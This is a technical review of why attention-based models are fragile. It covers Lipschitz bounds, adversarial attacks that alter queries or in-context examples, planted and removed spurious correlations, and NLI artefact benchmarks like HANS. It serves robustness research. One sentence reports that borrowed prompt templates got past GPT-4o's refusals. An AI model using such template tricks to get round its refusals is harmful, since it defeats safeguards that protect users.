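A function's Lipschitz constant is the largest possible ratio between a change in its output and the change in input that caused it. The review *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan, 2026) gives softmax a constant of exactly 1/2, so the attention weights never change by more than half as much as the scores. *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention* (Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih, 2021) proves that self-attention as a whole has no such limit. The scores are products of token vectors, so the same small change to one token alters the scores more when the other tokens' vectors are longer.

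Three tokens whose vectors are single numbers, 0, 10 and −10, illustrate the idea of the proof. Suppose the query, key and value matrices all equal 1, so the score between two tokens is their product. When the layer updates the first token, every score is 0, each token gets a third of the weight, and the output is the average, 0. If the first token moves from 0 to 0.1, the scores become 0.01, 1 and −1, the weights become 0.25, 0.66 and 0.09, and the output jumps to 5.8. If the other two tokens were 100 and −100, moving the first token by only 0.01 would raise the output to about 57.

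In general, when the token being updated is at zero, the rate at which its output responds to its own movement is

a · Var(x) + 1/N

where a is the product of the query and key weights, N is the number of tokens and Var(x) is the variance of the token values. The variance appears because spreading the tokens out has two effects. It makes the scores respond more to a small movement, and it increases the distance between the values that the layer is mixing. The variance is 67 in the first example and 6,667 in the second. It has no upper limit if the inputs have none, so no finite Lipschitz constant can cover all inputs. Kim and colleagues extended the proof to vectors of any size and to attention with several heads. They also designed a variant of attention, based on distances instead of dot products, that has a finite constant.

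Unlike attention, fully connected and convolutional networks have finite Lipschitz constants. But this difference is weak evidence that attention causes adversarial failures, because researchers found adversarial examples in those older networks before the transformer existed. A finite constant does not protect a network if the constant is large.

### Limits on realistic inputs

Real token vectors are bounded. *Memory Limitations of Prompt Tuning in Transformers* (2025) points out that the set of possible inputs is finite in practice, so the absence of a global constant matters little. Kim and colleagues caution, however, that knowing a constant exists is not enough to determine its size.

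Castin, Ablin and Peyré (2024), in *How Smooth Is Attention?*, calculated how large it can be. For texts of n tokens whose vectors have length at most R, they proved that the Lipschitz constant L of a single attention head satisfies

L ≤ √3 · ‖V‖ · √( ‖A‖² R⁴ (4n + 1) + n )

Here V is the value matrix, A combines the query and key matrices, and the double bars denote the largest factor by which a matrix can stretch a vector. For long token vectors, the bound grows with R², as does the variance in the earlier proof. The bound also grows with the square root of the text's length, so making a text four times as long roughly doubles it.

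The square root can come from combining changes across the whole text. Suppose that all 100 tokens in a text give nearly all their attention to the same token, and that the value matrix leaves vectors unchanged. If that token moves by a distance of 1, each output moves by about 1, no further than the input did. Together the 100 outputs form one long vector, which moves by about √100, or 10.

Transformers normalise the token vectors before attention, and this rescaling determines R. Castin and colleagues could therefore treat R as a fixed property of the trained network, whatever the text. RMSNorm, a common form of normalisation, also keeps the vectors away from zero, the point where Kim and colleagues evaluated the derivative. However, the query matrix can still turn a normalised vector into a query close to zero. Normalisation therefore guarantees a finite bound, but not a small one. Castin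 and colleagues also proved that some inputs reach the square-root growth rate at realistic text lengths.

On ordinary text, attention's sensitivity to small input changes usually grows more slowly than the square root of the text's length. Researchers measured the local Lipschitz constant, which describes the response to very small changes around one particular input, in BERT's attention layers on passages of up to 100 tokens from *Alice in Wonderland*. It grew roughly with the fourth root of the length, so a passage 16 times as long had a constant about twice as high, rather than the four times that square-root growth would give. Inputs that the researchers constructed to be difficult did show square-root growth. In pretrained GPT-2, the constant could grow even faster than the square root, apparently because the model's token vectors varied in size with the length of the text, even after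 normalisation.

The local constant also depends on how a head currently divides its attention. The bound derived in *Pay Attention to Attention Distribution* (2025), which Luo and colleagues reproduce, contains the derivative of softmax at the current weights. Its size is 1/2 when two tokens share the attention equally, 1/n when n tokens do, and almost 0 when one token has nearly all of it. A very small change in the vectors therefore moves attention most easily when two tokens split it about equally. When one token has nearly all the attention, small changes hardly move the weights, but replacing or inserting a word makes a larger change.

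### What a worst-case bound can prove

A Lipschitz bound can prove that an attack will fail. If a classifier gives "negative" a score of 3 and "positive" a score of 1, and neither score can change by more than 10 times the change in the input, then no change smaller than 0.1 can reverse the label. A large bound doesn't prove that an attack will succeed. The true constant may be much smaller than the bound, the worst case may occur at some other input, and even a large change in the output may not change the label.

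The calculated bound on how much a network's output can change may be far larger than the change that actually occurs. In *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025) trained 145-million-parameter transformers while restricting how far each weight matrix could stretch a vector. They calculated the bound for the whole network by combining the bounds for its parts. A model with a bound below 10 predicted the next token correctly 21% of the time, compared with 39.4% for an ordinary model. To match the ordinary model, they had to let the bound rise to 10²⁶⁴.

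A bound that large guarantees nothing, because it multiplies worst cases that need not occur together. On a batch of 393,000 tokens, the largest activation in the constrained model was 160, versus 148,480 in the ordinary one. Newhouse and colleagues concluded that their model operates far from its worst case.

In a comparison of two small image classifiers without attention, the one with the smaller bound was more robust. Both were about 45% accurate on clean images, but as the attacks grew stronger, the classifier with a bound of 15 stayed more accurate than the one with a bound of about 7,600. This is only one pair of networks, and they also differed in training method.

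### When the best clean classifier is fragile

Bounds describe what attention could do with any weights, but robustness also depends on the weights that training produces. Researchers can calculate those weights exactly for linear transformers, which are simplified models without softmax or feed-forward layers. Most of this work concerns in-context learning, in which a model infers a task from examples in its input without changing its parameters.

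Kumano (2026), in *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures*, studied tasks with two classes of points. Each class forms a bell-shaped cloud around its own centre, and the two centres lie on opposite sides of zero. Every task rotates the clouds in a new random direction, so the model has to work out the direction from labelled examples in its prompt. It then classifies one more point, the query. An attacker may move the query by up to a fixed distance but cannot change the examples.

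The robust error is the probability that some allowed movement of the query, including none, leads to the wrong label. Kumano compared it with the lowest robust error that any classifier could achieve, even one that knew the clouds exactly.

The best classifier for clean points weights each feature by its mean divided by its variance, so a feature with a tiny mean can get a large weight if it hardly varies. The best classifier under attack adds a constant τ to the variance before dividing, and τ increases with how far the attacker is allowed to move a point. This reduces the weight of features with a small mean and low variance.

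For example, suppose feature A has mean 1 and variance 1, and feature B has mean 0.1 and variance 0.01. On clean data the two are equally informative. An attacker who can move the query by 0.2 barely affects A but can push B to the opposite side of zero.

| Classifier | Relative weights of A and B | Error on clean points | Robust error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Best for clean points | 1 and 10 | 8% | 50% |
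| Best under attack | 1 and 0.54 | 15% | 20% |

Standard pretraining leads to the first classifier. More data only brings the model closer to it, so, as Kumano proved, the robust error stays above the optimum even with unlimited tasks and examples. This does not hold when all the features that carry information about the label have the same variance, because the two classifiers are then identical.

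Feature B is a non-robust feature, meaning that it predicts the label on ordinary data, but a change too small to matter to a person can reverse it. In this model, feature B is part of how the two classes really differ, so its correlation with the label is not spurious. An adversarial failure can therefore come from relying on a valid correlation. Any method that found the best classifier for clean points would have the same weakness, so the failure does not depend on attention.

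At each step, adversarial pretraining moves the query as far as allowed in the most harmful direction and then trains the model on the result. Kumano proved that a linear transformer pretrained this way, with enough layers, approaches the lowest possible robust error on new tasks, using only clean examples in its prompt and no further training. With T pretraining tasks and N examples per prompt, the remaining gap shrinks at least as fast as 1/√T + 1/N. The number of layers that guarantees this depends on how many different variances the informative features have.

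Adversarial pretraining lowers accuracy on clean data, and Kumano proved that unlimited data does not remove this loss. In simulations with ten-layer models and 1,000 examples per prompt, standard pretraining gave 98.4% accuracy on clean queries and 45.1% under attack, while adversarial pretraining gave 94.0% and 77.6%. Robust prediction can also require more examples. In one version of the problem, clean prediction needed one example to come within a fixed distance of its optimum, while robust prediction needed a number proportional to the square root of the number of features to come equally close to its own.

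Kumano found the same pattern in six-layer transformers with softmax and feed-forward layers, on tasks that involved distinguishing two kinds of image. On Caltech-256, adversarial pretraining raised accuracy under attack from 23.8% to 62.4% and lowered clean accuracy from 78.0% to 74.6%. On Tiny ImageNet, accuracy under attack rose from 27.6% to 52.8%, but clean accuracy fell by about ten points. The attacks changed a compressed numerical description of each image, not its pixels.

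### Altering the examples in a prompt

An attacker might instead change the examples in the prompt and leave the query alone. Anwar, von Oswald and colleagues tested this with linear regression in *Understanding In-Context Learning of Linear Models in Transformers Through an Adversarial Lens* (2024). Each prompt contained up to 40 examples, each with an input x, a list of 20 numbers, and an output y, a weighted sum of those numbers. The model had to infer the weights and predict y for a new x. The attacker replaced some of the examples to make the model give a chosen wrong answer.

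Anwar and colleagues proved that an attacker can make a one-layer linear transformer give any answer by replacing a single example. The trained model multiplies each example's y by the dot product of that example's x with the new x, and its prediction is the average of these products, apart from a constant factor. If the dot product for one of 40 examples is 2, that example contributes 0.05y to the average. Lowering its y by 200 lowers the average by 10, and larger changes to y can shift the prediction by any amount.

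This attack works because the learned procedure cannot detect and discard an outlier. Unlike in the four-token example, a high score for one token takes no weight away from the others, because this model has no softmax. Anwar and colleagues note that ordinary least squares, the standard statistical method for such problems, has the same weakness, though it involves neither attention nor training on earlier tasks.

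GPT-2-type transformers, which use softmax, also failed. Altering the x of one example brought an eight-layer model's answer close to the attacker's target, while altering only y usually required several examples. The formula for controlling a linear transformer's answer made these models less accurate but did not steer them to the chosen answer, so they had evidently learned a different procedure with its own weaknesses. Longer prompts helped the models resist attack when the number of altered examples was fixed, but not when the proportion was fixed.

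Adversarial training worked well here too. Models trained against three altered examples became much more robust to attacks on seven, and adding adversarial training at the end worked about as well as using it from the start. Clean accuracy fell very slightly when the attacks altered x and moderately when they altered y. These results are more encouraging than Kumano's, but they concern a different attacker and a simpler task, in which the clean data contain no noise.

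Evidence on whether larger models are safer is mixed. Anwar and colleagues saw no consistent benefit from adding layers. Zhang, Zhang and Liu (2026), in *Bigger Is Safer*, derived a worst-case bound for linear attention on regression tasks that differ from those in pretraining. Under this bound, the tolerable difference grows at least as fast as the square root of the size of each attention head, and simulations came close to that rate. But the trained model in their theory performs ridge regression, a variant of least squares whose formula does not contain the head size, so it is unclear why larger heads should help. Their result also concerns a shift in the tasks, not tampering with the examples.

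### From vectors to sentences

In most of these theories, an attacker can move a vector by any small amount in any direction, but someone attacking a text classifier has to choose tokens from a fixed vocabulary. The most harmful nearby vector may not correspond to any token, which would make that attack impossible. But replacing one token with another can move an embedding much further than the distance a guarantee covers. Castin and colleagues also fed their difficult inputs directly into an attention layer as vectors, and there may be no text that produces them.

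Linear transformers also lack feed-forward layers, which can amplify or cancel the information attention brings to a token. Even if "Spielberg" gets 83% of the attention weight in one head, it makes the review look positive only if later computation treats its value vector as a sign of praise. The proofs do not extend to the image models and GPT-2-type models in these experiments, which did have feed-forward layers.

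Finally, distance between vectors is a poor measure of a change in meaning. Inserting "Spielberg" into "a dull film" should not change the label, while replacing "dull" with "brilliant" should reverse it. A Lipschitz bound limits the response to both edits according to how far the vectors move. A classifier that never responded strongly to a single word would be safe from the first edit but get the second one wrong.

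## Experiments that plant or remove a correlation in the training data

Researchers can investigate which words a trained classifier depends on, and how it came to depend on them, by changing the training data and seeing whether the errors change too. They can't learn either from a bound on how far vectors can move.

A classifier might read the premise "The stadium was empty" and wrongly label the hypothesis "Nobody was in the stadium" a contradiction. The cause may be that "nobody" occurred mostly with contradictions in training, or that the model never learned what "empty" implies. In the second case, it would make the same mistake even if "nobody" had been equally common with every label. Comparing existing datasets doesn't show which explanation is right, because they differ in length, topic and authorship as well as in cues. In a controlled experiment, researchers train two copies of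 the model on data that differ only in how often "nobody" occurs with each label. If only the copy trained on the uneven data makes the error, and the result holds across repeated training runs, the correlation caused it.

Planting a correlation in the training data shows that correlations of that kind can cause failures, while removing one from real data shows whether it contributes to failures that already occur. Editing only the test sentence gives weaker evidence. If deleting "nobody" changes the predicted label, the model responds to the word, but it may have learned that response in pretraining. The main experiments below used only transformers, so they do not test the role of self-attention.

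### Tying sentence templates to subject areas

In *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) planted a correlation between sentence structure and topic. They took facts from Wikipedia that link a subject to an object, such as Paris to France, and sorted them by relation (country, occupation, author and so on). Each relation got its own template, a fixed sequence of parts of speech. They kept the templates deliberately vague so that no phrase like "is located in" would reveal the topic. The training set had 21,606 examples, covering 10,225 subjects and 17 relations about places, people, organisations and creative works.

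Shaib and colleagues fine-tuned OLMo-2, a family of open language models, at 1, 7 and 13 billion parameters. Each test required the model to supply the object. In-domain tests used the template that training had tied to the relation. Cross-domain tests put the same pair into another relation's template, for instance a country pair into the template for genres. They also reworded each template in four ways. The table gives accuracy for the instruction-tuned models, in-domain first and cross-domain second.

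| Wording | Example from the country template | 1B | 7B | 13B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Exact | "is generally understood to have a fundamental association with" | 0.93 / 0.42 | 0.92 / 0.51 | 0.94 / 0.40 |
| Synonyms | "is broadly accepted to have a significant connection to" | 0.91 / 0.40 | 0.91 / 0.43 | 0.93 / 0.42 |
| Antonyms | "is specifically perceived to lack a superficial detachment with" | 0.90 / 0.41 | 0.90 / 0.49 | 0.93 / 0.56 |
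| Random words | "operates bleakly frozen to squeeze every purple happiness under" | 0.24 / 0.25 | 0.22 / 0.27 | 0.13 / 0.24 |
| Paraphrase | "a fundamental association exists between" | 0.53 / 0.44 | 0.75 / 0.63 | 0.84 / 0.50 |

With the exact training wording, switching to another relation's template lowered scores by 41 to 54 points, with the largest drop in the largest model. Models without instruction tuning showed a similar drop, scoring 0.91 to 0.94 in-domain and 0.35 to 0.47 across domains.

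The sequence of parts of speech alone was rarely enough to produce the answer. Prompts with random words in the right grammatical slots scored only 0.13 to 0.24 in-domain, no better than the same kind of nonsense in the wrong template. The paper's best-known example, in which a model answered the nonsense question "Quickly sit Paris clouded?" with "France", is not typical.

Shaib and colleagues put more weight on the antonyms, which scored about as well as the synonyms, and conclude that syntax can override meaning. The example in the table is a poor test of this, because "lack a superficial detachment" means roughly the same as "be associated". Other antonyms, such as "rarely connects to", are clearer, but a sentence that says Paris rarely connects to something has no single correct ending, so it is hard to say how a model that understood it should complete it.

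The vagueness of the templates also affects how to interpret the cross-domain drop. When the researchers put Catalonia into the template for what kind of thing a subject is, the model answered "province", which they scored as an error because they expected "Spain". But the prompt's only wording for the relation was "a fundamental association", and in training the answer to that template had always been a kind of thing, so the template was the only clue to which fact was wanted. The experiment is therefore good evidence that a planted link between structure and subject area can control a model's answers, but weaker evidence that models prefer structure to meaning, because the prompt's meaning didn't specify which fact to give. A prompt that used "is located in" with the structure of the wrong template would have put structure and meaning in conflict.

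A rival explanation is that the models memorised entity pairs. A model that had memorised "Paris goes with France" would answer "France" whatever the sentence said. Shaib and colleagues point out that such a model would score well with every wording in both conditions, which these models did not. Memorisation could still explain part of the result, including the 40% to 51% of answers that stayed correct in the wrong template. Each subject appeared in only about two training examples on average, and many of the facts were probably in the pretraining data. Training another copy on the same pairs, with the templates shuffled among the relations, would separate the two explanations. If the cross-domain drop disappeared in that copy, the planted correlation must have caused it.

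### Models with unknown training data, and models that reason

Shaib and colleagues also looked for the same dependence in models they had not trained. They took prompt templates from FlanV2, a public collection of instruction-tuning data, and tried each input with every template for its task. They counted a template as in-domain for an input if it led the model to the right answer, and as cross-domain otherwise. They then reworded both kinds of template. When the rewording used synonyms, accuracy on a sentiment task was 0.85 in-domain and 0.48 cross-domain for OLMo-2-7B, and 0.69 and 0.36 for GPT-4o. Llama-4-Maverick scored 0.33 in both.

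Sorting prompts by whether the model first answered them correctly creates a gap in scores even without a training correlation. A prompt that produced a right answer will usually do so again after a synonym is swapped in, whatever the reason for the first success. If rewording left the correctness of 80% of answers in each group unchanged, the initially right group would score 0.80 and the initially wrong group 0.20. The benchmark therefore detects sensitivity to wording but does not identify its source. Shaib and colleagues call their GPT-4o and Llama-4 results speculative because only OLMo-2-7B is known to have trained on these data. Their GPT-4o evidence that borrowed templates can get past a model's refusals has the same limit.

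They did not test reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. Zhong, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *From Shortcuts to Reasoning*, found that these steps gave models little protection from shortcuts. They studied questions about what the characters in a story believe. On one popular dataset, a simple rule about where an object was when a certain character left the scene gave the right answer 95% of the time.

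They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on another dataset with shortcuts, using reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers after written reasoning. Its accuracy rose from 62.0% to 94.3% on that dataset but fell from 43.6% to 35.3% on the dataset with the 95% rule. Ordinary fine-tuning on the answers alone gave almost the same scores, 95.8% and 34.2%. On datasets where an audit had found no shortcuts, reinforcement learning with reasoning did better than ordinary fine-tuning and carried over better to new material.

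This suggests that the data matter more than the training method, but Zhong and colleagues studied shortcuts that were already in the data and did not retrain on a repaired version of the same dataset. The second test also contained a shortcut, so a low score on it does not clearly indicate poor reasoning. *When Confidence Rises Too Early* (2026) describes a cleaner design that plants hints in the inputs during reinforcement learning. It classes a chain of reasoning as a shortcut if the answer is right with the hint and wrong when the hint is removed.

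### Two features that both predict the label

In the most extreme planting experiments, two features each predict the label perfectly. Researchers fine-tuned Qwen3-1.7B, a small open language model, to sort passages into two categories labeled X and Y. They wanted it to separate code from prose, but all the code in the training data was in Spanish and all the prose was in English. When they tested the model on Spanish prose and English code, it sorted the passages by language.

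The training data could not have corrected the model, because either rule gave zero errors. *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes the general problem in causal terms. The intentions of whoever assembles a dataset determine both the task it teaches and the persona in which the examples are written. Fine-tuning teaches the model both, and the model can then adopt the persona when answering prompts on unrelated subjects.

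The researchers who trained the language classifier repeated the contest with 37 features in 663 pairings. They gave each feature a strength, like a chess rating, and the difference between two strengths predicted which feature the model would follow and how firmly. When they left a pair out of the fitting, the strengths predicted its winner 92% of the time. Language ranked near the top, as did spelling with digits in place of letters. Whether a passage contained lies ranked near the bottom. The order was similar in other models with up to 32 billion parameters.

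Hermann and colleagues found a bias toward easily available features in networks without attention and on data without text. The feature strengths extend that result to transformers processing text passages, where the model consistently relied on some features more than others even though all were equally predictive.

Instructing the fine-tuned classifier in the prompt to distinguish code from prose made it do so, and similar instructions helped with most other pairs. Adding one of the missing combinations to the training data, such as English code labeled as code, also helped. The model then handled the remaining combination correctly in 69% of pairs, but usually failed when the unwanted feature was much stronger. When the researchers added counterexamples in smaller quantities, the effect depended on the number of counterexamples, not their share of the dataset.

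AI agents ran most of these experiments. The lead researcher thought at least one conclusion was more likely than not to be wrong, but was about 80% confident in the overall picture. The language result is simple enough to be fairly reliable, though the exact strengths are less certain.

### Removing a correlation from a language model's data

*When Bias Pretends to Be Truth* (2025) varied the strength of correlations planted in the training data of models with 100 million to 1 billion parameters. The models also learned to answer "I don't know" about unfamiliar people. With stronger correlations, they recalled fewer facts about the people they had learned about and were less likely to answer "I don't know" about the others. Larger models did no better. Because the failures grew with the strength of the correlation, the experiment is better causal evidence than a single comparison would be.

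Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Chunky Post-Training*, removed a correlation that nobody had planted. They worked with Tülu 3, a language model whose developers published all its fine-tuning data. About 250 of the roughly 940,000 examples in that data ask about an invention that never happened, such as James Watt inventing the airplane, and give a reply that rejects the premise. The finished model also rejects true premises in this format. If a user asks when Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod, it may reply that he didn't.

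Murray and colleagues retrained the model with different numbers of these examples, and it denied fewer true facts when there were fewer of them. Keeping the examples and adding questions with true premises also reduced these denials, so the cause was the imbalance and not the rejections themselves. Every version still rejected over 90% of false premises. This is close to the ideal removal experiment, since the architecture stayed the same and the error rate changed with the data. Just 250 examples had this effect in a very large dataset, which also fits the finding that the number of examples matters more than their share.

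The 250 questions belong to a set of about 11,000 prompts used to train the model to push back against users. Leaving out the rest of that set as well lowered the rate of false denials further, so the question format was not the only source of the problem. The retraining covered only supervised fine-tuning, and Murray and colleagues report early signs that later reinforcement learning can strengthen or weaken such behavior.

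### Finding the cues first

Researchers must identify a correlation before they can remove it. In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) automated this search and tested it mainly on BERT and RoBERTa, which they fine-tuned on MNLI, a large NLI dataset.

UNMASK starts by showing GPT-4o small batches of training examples without their labels. GPT-4o proposes surface patterns that seem irrelevant to the task and writes each one as a line of code that returns true or false for any sentence pair. For example, one line checks whether the hypothesis contains a word like "never" or "not". From 5,000 NLI examples, this produced 625 candidates, and removing faulty code and near-duplicates left 172.

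Ravuru and Srivastava then narrowed the list with statistical tests. A pattern passed if it was significantly associated with a label in one part of the data, after a correction for the number of tests, and again in a part held back for replication. They kept the ten best patterns, including negation in the hypothesis. Of the pairs with a negated hypothesis, 53% were contradictions, compared with a third of all pairs.

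The next stage edits sentence pairs to test whether a trained classifier uses each pattern. GPT-4o rewrites a pair to remove the pattern but keep the correct label. The code checks that the pattern is gone, and a second language model labels the rewritten pair without seeing the intended label. If the classifier's probability for the label associated with the pattern falls by more than 3 points on average, and the drop is statistically significant, UNMASK counts the pattern as used by the classifier. The table shows six of the ten.

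| Cue | Associated label | Pairs with the cue that have this label | Drop in BERT's probability, in points | Used by |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| More than two words in common | Entailment | 39% | 15.0 | Both |
| More than half the words in common | Entailment | 54% | 13.2 | Both |
| Hypothesis over 1.5 times as long as premise | Neutral | 60% | 11.1 | Both |
| Negation in hypothesis | Contradiction | 53% | 7.9 | Both |
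| "There", "is" or similar in premise, "no" or "none" in hypothesis | Contradiction | 72% | 6.8 | BERT |
| "Always", "all" or "every" in premise, "never", "none" or "no" in hypothesis | Contradiction | 83% | 7.4 | Neither |

BERT used nine of the cues and RoBERTa used six, and the results were the same in three training runs. The two models have the same basic attention design and differ mainly in pretraining, so attention is unlikely to explain the difference.

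The cue with the largest effect on BERT was the least predictive in the table but by far the most common. That fits the earlier calculation, in which the reward for a cue depends on both how often it occurs and how well it predicts. Ravuru and Srivastava count the cue in the last row as unused, but the drop was about as large as for negation in general. It was not statistically significant, but the test used only 27 edited pairs, too few to detect an effect of that size reliably.

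GPT-4o must rewrite much of a sentence to remove shared words, and its edits often remove several cues at once, so the measured drop is an upper limit on what any one cue contributes. A reviewer found that 45 of 50 NLI edits kept the correct label. In one published example, GPT-4o replaced "neither" and "no one" with "cannot" and "unknown". The sentence was still as negative as before, but the code accepted the edit because its list of negations doesn't include "cannot".

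UNMASK found no cues that BERT relied on in film reviews. It tested 13 patterns across two datasets, all consisting of sentiment words such as "superb" and "terrible", and removing them hardly changed BERT's predictions. Ravuru and Srivastava had expected this, since such words express what the task measures. A long review also contains plenty of other evidence, so the prediction can stay the same even when a word the model uses is removed. The result doesn't conflict with Wang and Culotta's finding about Spielberg, because none of the patterns included a director's name.

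Some cues are harder to classify as spurious or genuine. On a dataset of online comments, UNMASK listed insults such as "idiot" as a spurious cue for toxicity, with the largest effect of all. But an insult is often what makes a comment toxic, so by the argument about sentiment words it should count as genuine.

### Reweighting the training data

UNMASK's final stage uses the cues to divide the training data into groups, such as contradictions with a negation, contradictions without one, and entailments with one. Sampling equally from every group breaks the link between cue and label. In the "nobody" example from earlier, only 100 of the 1,000 hypotheses were entailments. Keeping 100 with each label would leave the word with no predictive value, but it would also discard 700 examples.

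*On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* describes deep feature reweighting, which uses such data to retrain only a network's last layer. On the online comments, this raised BERT's accuracy on the group where it did worst from 59.0% to 71.8%. Earlier work using hand-labelled groups reached 70.1%. On NLI, however, the method lowered BERT's ordinary accuracy by 3.4 points and did not improve its robustness. Ravuru and Srivastava suggest that the NLI cues are spread too widely across the three labels for retraining the last layer to correct.

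A different method worked best on NLI. It trains a small model that sees only the cues, and combines that model's prediction with the main model's during training. Once the small model has accounted for a cue such as "nobody", most of the remaining error comes from examples where the cue misleads, so the main model has to learn from those. The best version also gave extra weight to rare combinations of cue and label. It raised BERT's score from 52.4% to 65.0% on HANS, a test in which the hypothesis reuses the premise's words but often doesn't follow from it. RoBERTa started at 74.5% and gained 4.1 points. BERT's accuracy on ordinary MNLI examples fell by at most 1.2 points.

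Because the architecture stayed the same, the gain is good evidence that the correlations had caused some of BERT's errors, though they may not have caused all of them. On the three kinds of HANS item where shared words mislead, BERT's accuracy rose from 10% to 55%, from 1% to 19%, and from 5% to 35%. Guessing between the two possible answers would give 50%. Accuracy on the first kind also varied greatly between training runs.

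### Counterfactual data and the cues that remain

To make counterfactually augmented data, an editor changes an example's meaning just enough to change its label and leaves everything else alone, whereas UNMASK's edits remove a cue and keep the label. For example, the premise "The stadium was full" contradicts the hypothesis "Nobody was in the stadium". Changing "full" to "empty" produces an entailment, and changing it to "old" produces a neutral pair. If editors wrote a premise for each of the other two labels for all 1,000 hypotheses with "nobody", the word would occur 1,000 times with each label, so it would no longer predict the label.

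The same edits would neutralise any other cue that the editors left in place, even one that nobody had noticed, whereas reweighting needs a list of cues. However, if editors usually produce a contradiction by inserting "not", the new examples strengthen the link between negation and contradiction. Ravuru and Srivastava kept their own edited sentences out of training partly for fear of new artefacts. They cite work by Joshi and He which found that the benefit of training on edited examples depends on the kind of edit.

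Whichever method researchers use, removing one cue may lead a model to rely on another. The feature-strength experiments suggest this because their ranking of features was almost perfectly consistent. A model that relied on language over tone, and on tone over truthfulness, nearly always relied on language over truthfulness. If a developer balanced the data for language, the classifier might then rely on tone. This is a conjecture, since those experiments compared two features at a time, and the results of a trial with six features at once matched the ranking less closely.

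UNMASK's results show that a model can still rely on cues even after a fix targets them. After deep feature reweighting, editing out one of the nine cues still changed BERT's predictions about 40% as much as it had before reweighting. Erasing the cues from BERT's internal vectors was more drastic, but it lowered ordinary accuracy by about 15 points, presumably because the same directions in those vectors also carried useful information. UNMASK is also limited to cues that a line of code can detect, which excludes topic and style.

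Two versions of BERT trained to rely less on cues still did worse than chance on Adversarial NLI, a collection of sentence pairs that people wrote to fool models. They got between 23% and 30% of the pairs right in each of its three parts, while guessing among the three labels would get about 33%.

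## Benchmark tests in which the usual cue is absent or misleading

Adversarial NLI is one of several test sets in which the cues that work on familiar data are missing or point to the wrong answer. Researchers can run these tests on trained models, including ones whose training data are secret. The results are harder to interpret than those from retraining experiments, because a low score can have causes other than reliance on a cue.

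### Answering without the premise

The best-known NLI datasets, SNLI and MNLI, contain cues because of how people wrote them. Crowd workers read a premise and wrote one hypothesis that was definitely true, one that might be true and one that was definitely false. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, trained a simple classifier on the hypotheses alone. It chose the right label for 67% of SNLI pairs and about 53% of MNLI pairs, compared with 34% to 35% for always choosing the most common label.

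Gururangan and colleagues call these patterns annotation artefacts and suggest that they come from workers' time-saving habits. Workers could quickly write a contradiction by negating the premise or by using "sleeping", which contradicts almost any activity. "Cat" also signalled a contradiction, probably because so many premises described dogs. SNLI's guidelines may have added to the problem. For the premise "Two dogs are running through a field", they gave "There are animals outdoors" as an example of entailment, and "animal" and "outdoors" became two of the strongest cues for that label.

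Replacing the crowd workers with language models doesn't solve the problem, since *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) found such cues in machine-written pairs too. The cues come from the writing task. *Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing* (2021) notes that negation is associated with contradiction in crowdsourced data but not in text written under more natural conditions.

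A high hypothesis-only score shows that a model could do well on the dataset without the premise, but not that a model given both sentences ignores the premise. To test whether models relied on cues in the hypothesis, Gururangan and colleagues called a test pair easy if their hypothesis-only classifier got it right and hard if it didn't. Three leading models of the time got 92% to 93% of the easy SNLI pairs right and 69% to 73% of the hard ones. The gap suggests they used the cues, although the hard pairs may also be harder in other ways. But a model that copied the hypothesis-only classifier would have got every hard pair wrong, so these models must have used the premise as well.

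Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, tested this more directly. They took pairs that a hypothesis-only model got right and edited the premise so that the correct label changed. Given both sentences, RoBERTa often followed the new premise rather than the cue in the hypothesis. Researchers have since used minimal pairs in this way to test current language models. *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* (2023) covered more tasks and found that whether models use the whole input depends on the task and the data, with some still relying on only part of it.

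### Sentences on which word overlap misleads

McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, guessed that NLI models had learned to treat a premise as entailing any hypothesis built from its words. This rule gives the right answer for "The judge was paid by the actor" and "The actor paid the judge". Their test set, HANS, also contains pairs such as "The doctor was paid by the actor" and "The doctor paid the actor", where the words match but the hypothesis doesn't follow.

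HANS also covers two narrower versions of the rule. In one, the hypothesis is a continuous stretch of the premise, as in "The doctor near the actor danced" and "The actor danced". In the other, it is a complete clause of the premise, as in "If the artist slept, the actor ran" and "The artist slept". BERT, fine-tuned on MNLI, scored 84% on ordinary MNLI pairs. The table gives its accuracy on HANS, where guessing would score 50%.

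| How the hypothesis reuses the premise | Hypothesis follows | Hypothesis doesn't follow |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Same words, rearranged or with gaps | 95% | 16% |
| Continuous stretch | 99% | 4% |
| Complete clause | 98% | 16% |

MNLI contains few examples that would have trained BERT to use anything other than the overlap rule. McCoy and colleagues counted 2,158 training pairs on which the rule gives the right answer and 261 on which it fails. In 133 of those 261, the premise contains a negation that the hypothesis lacks, so a model could classify them correctly by learning negation as a second cue.

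Three older models did worse than BERT, scoring 1% to 11% on the pairs where the hypothesis doesn't follow. One treated sentences as unordered collections of words, one read them in sequence, and one used parse trees. None was a transformer, so a network can fail this way without a transformer's stack of self-attention layers. BERT's lead isn't evidence that self-attention helps, because BERT had also been pretrained on far more text.

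When McCoy and colleagues added 30,000 pairs built like those in HANS to the training data, BERT got essentially all of the HANS pairs right, so its architecture was capable of the task. But part of the gain came from learning the sentence patterns. In one trial, the added data included passive sentences paired with hypotheses that didn't follow from them, but none paired with hypotheses that did. BERT then misclassified every pair of the missing kind, probably because the passive itself had become a cue.

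Reliance on word overlap doesn't fully explain a low score on HANS. *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (Joshi, Pan and He, 2022) compares HANS with ordinary MNLI pairs in which more than 80% of the hypothesis's words occur in the premise but the hypothesis doesn't follow. A large RoBERTa model classified 94% of the MNLI pairs correctly but only 56% of the HANS pairs. For BERT, the figures were 83% and 13%. Many HANS pairs require a model to interpret passives or words like "probably", which are rare in MNLI, so the models may have had too little training on these constructions.

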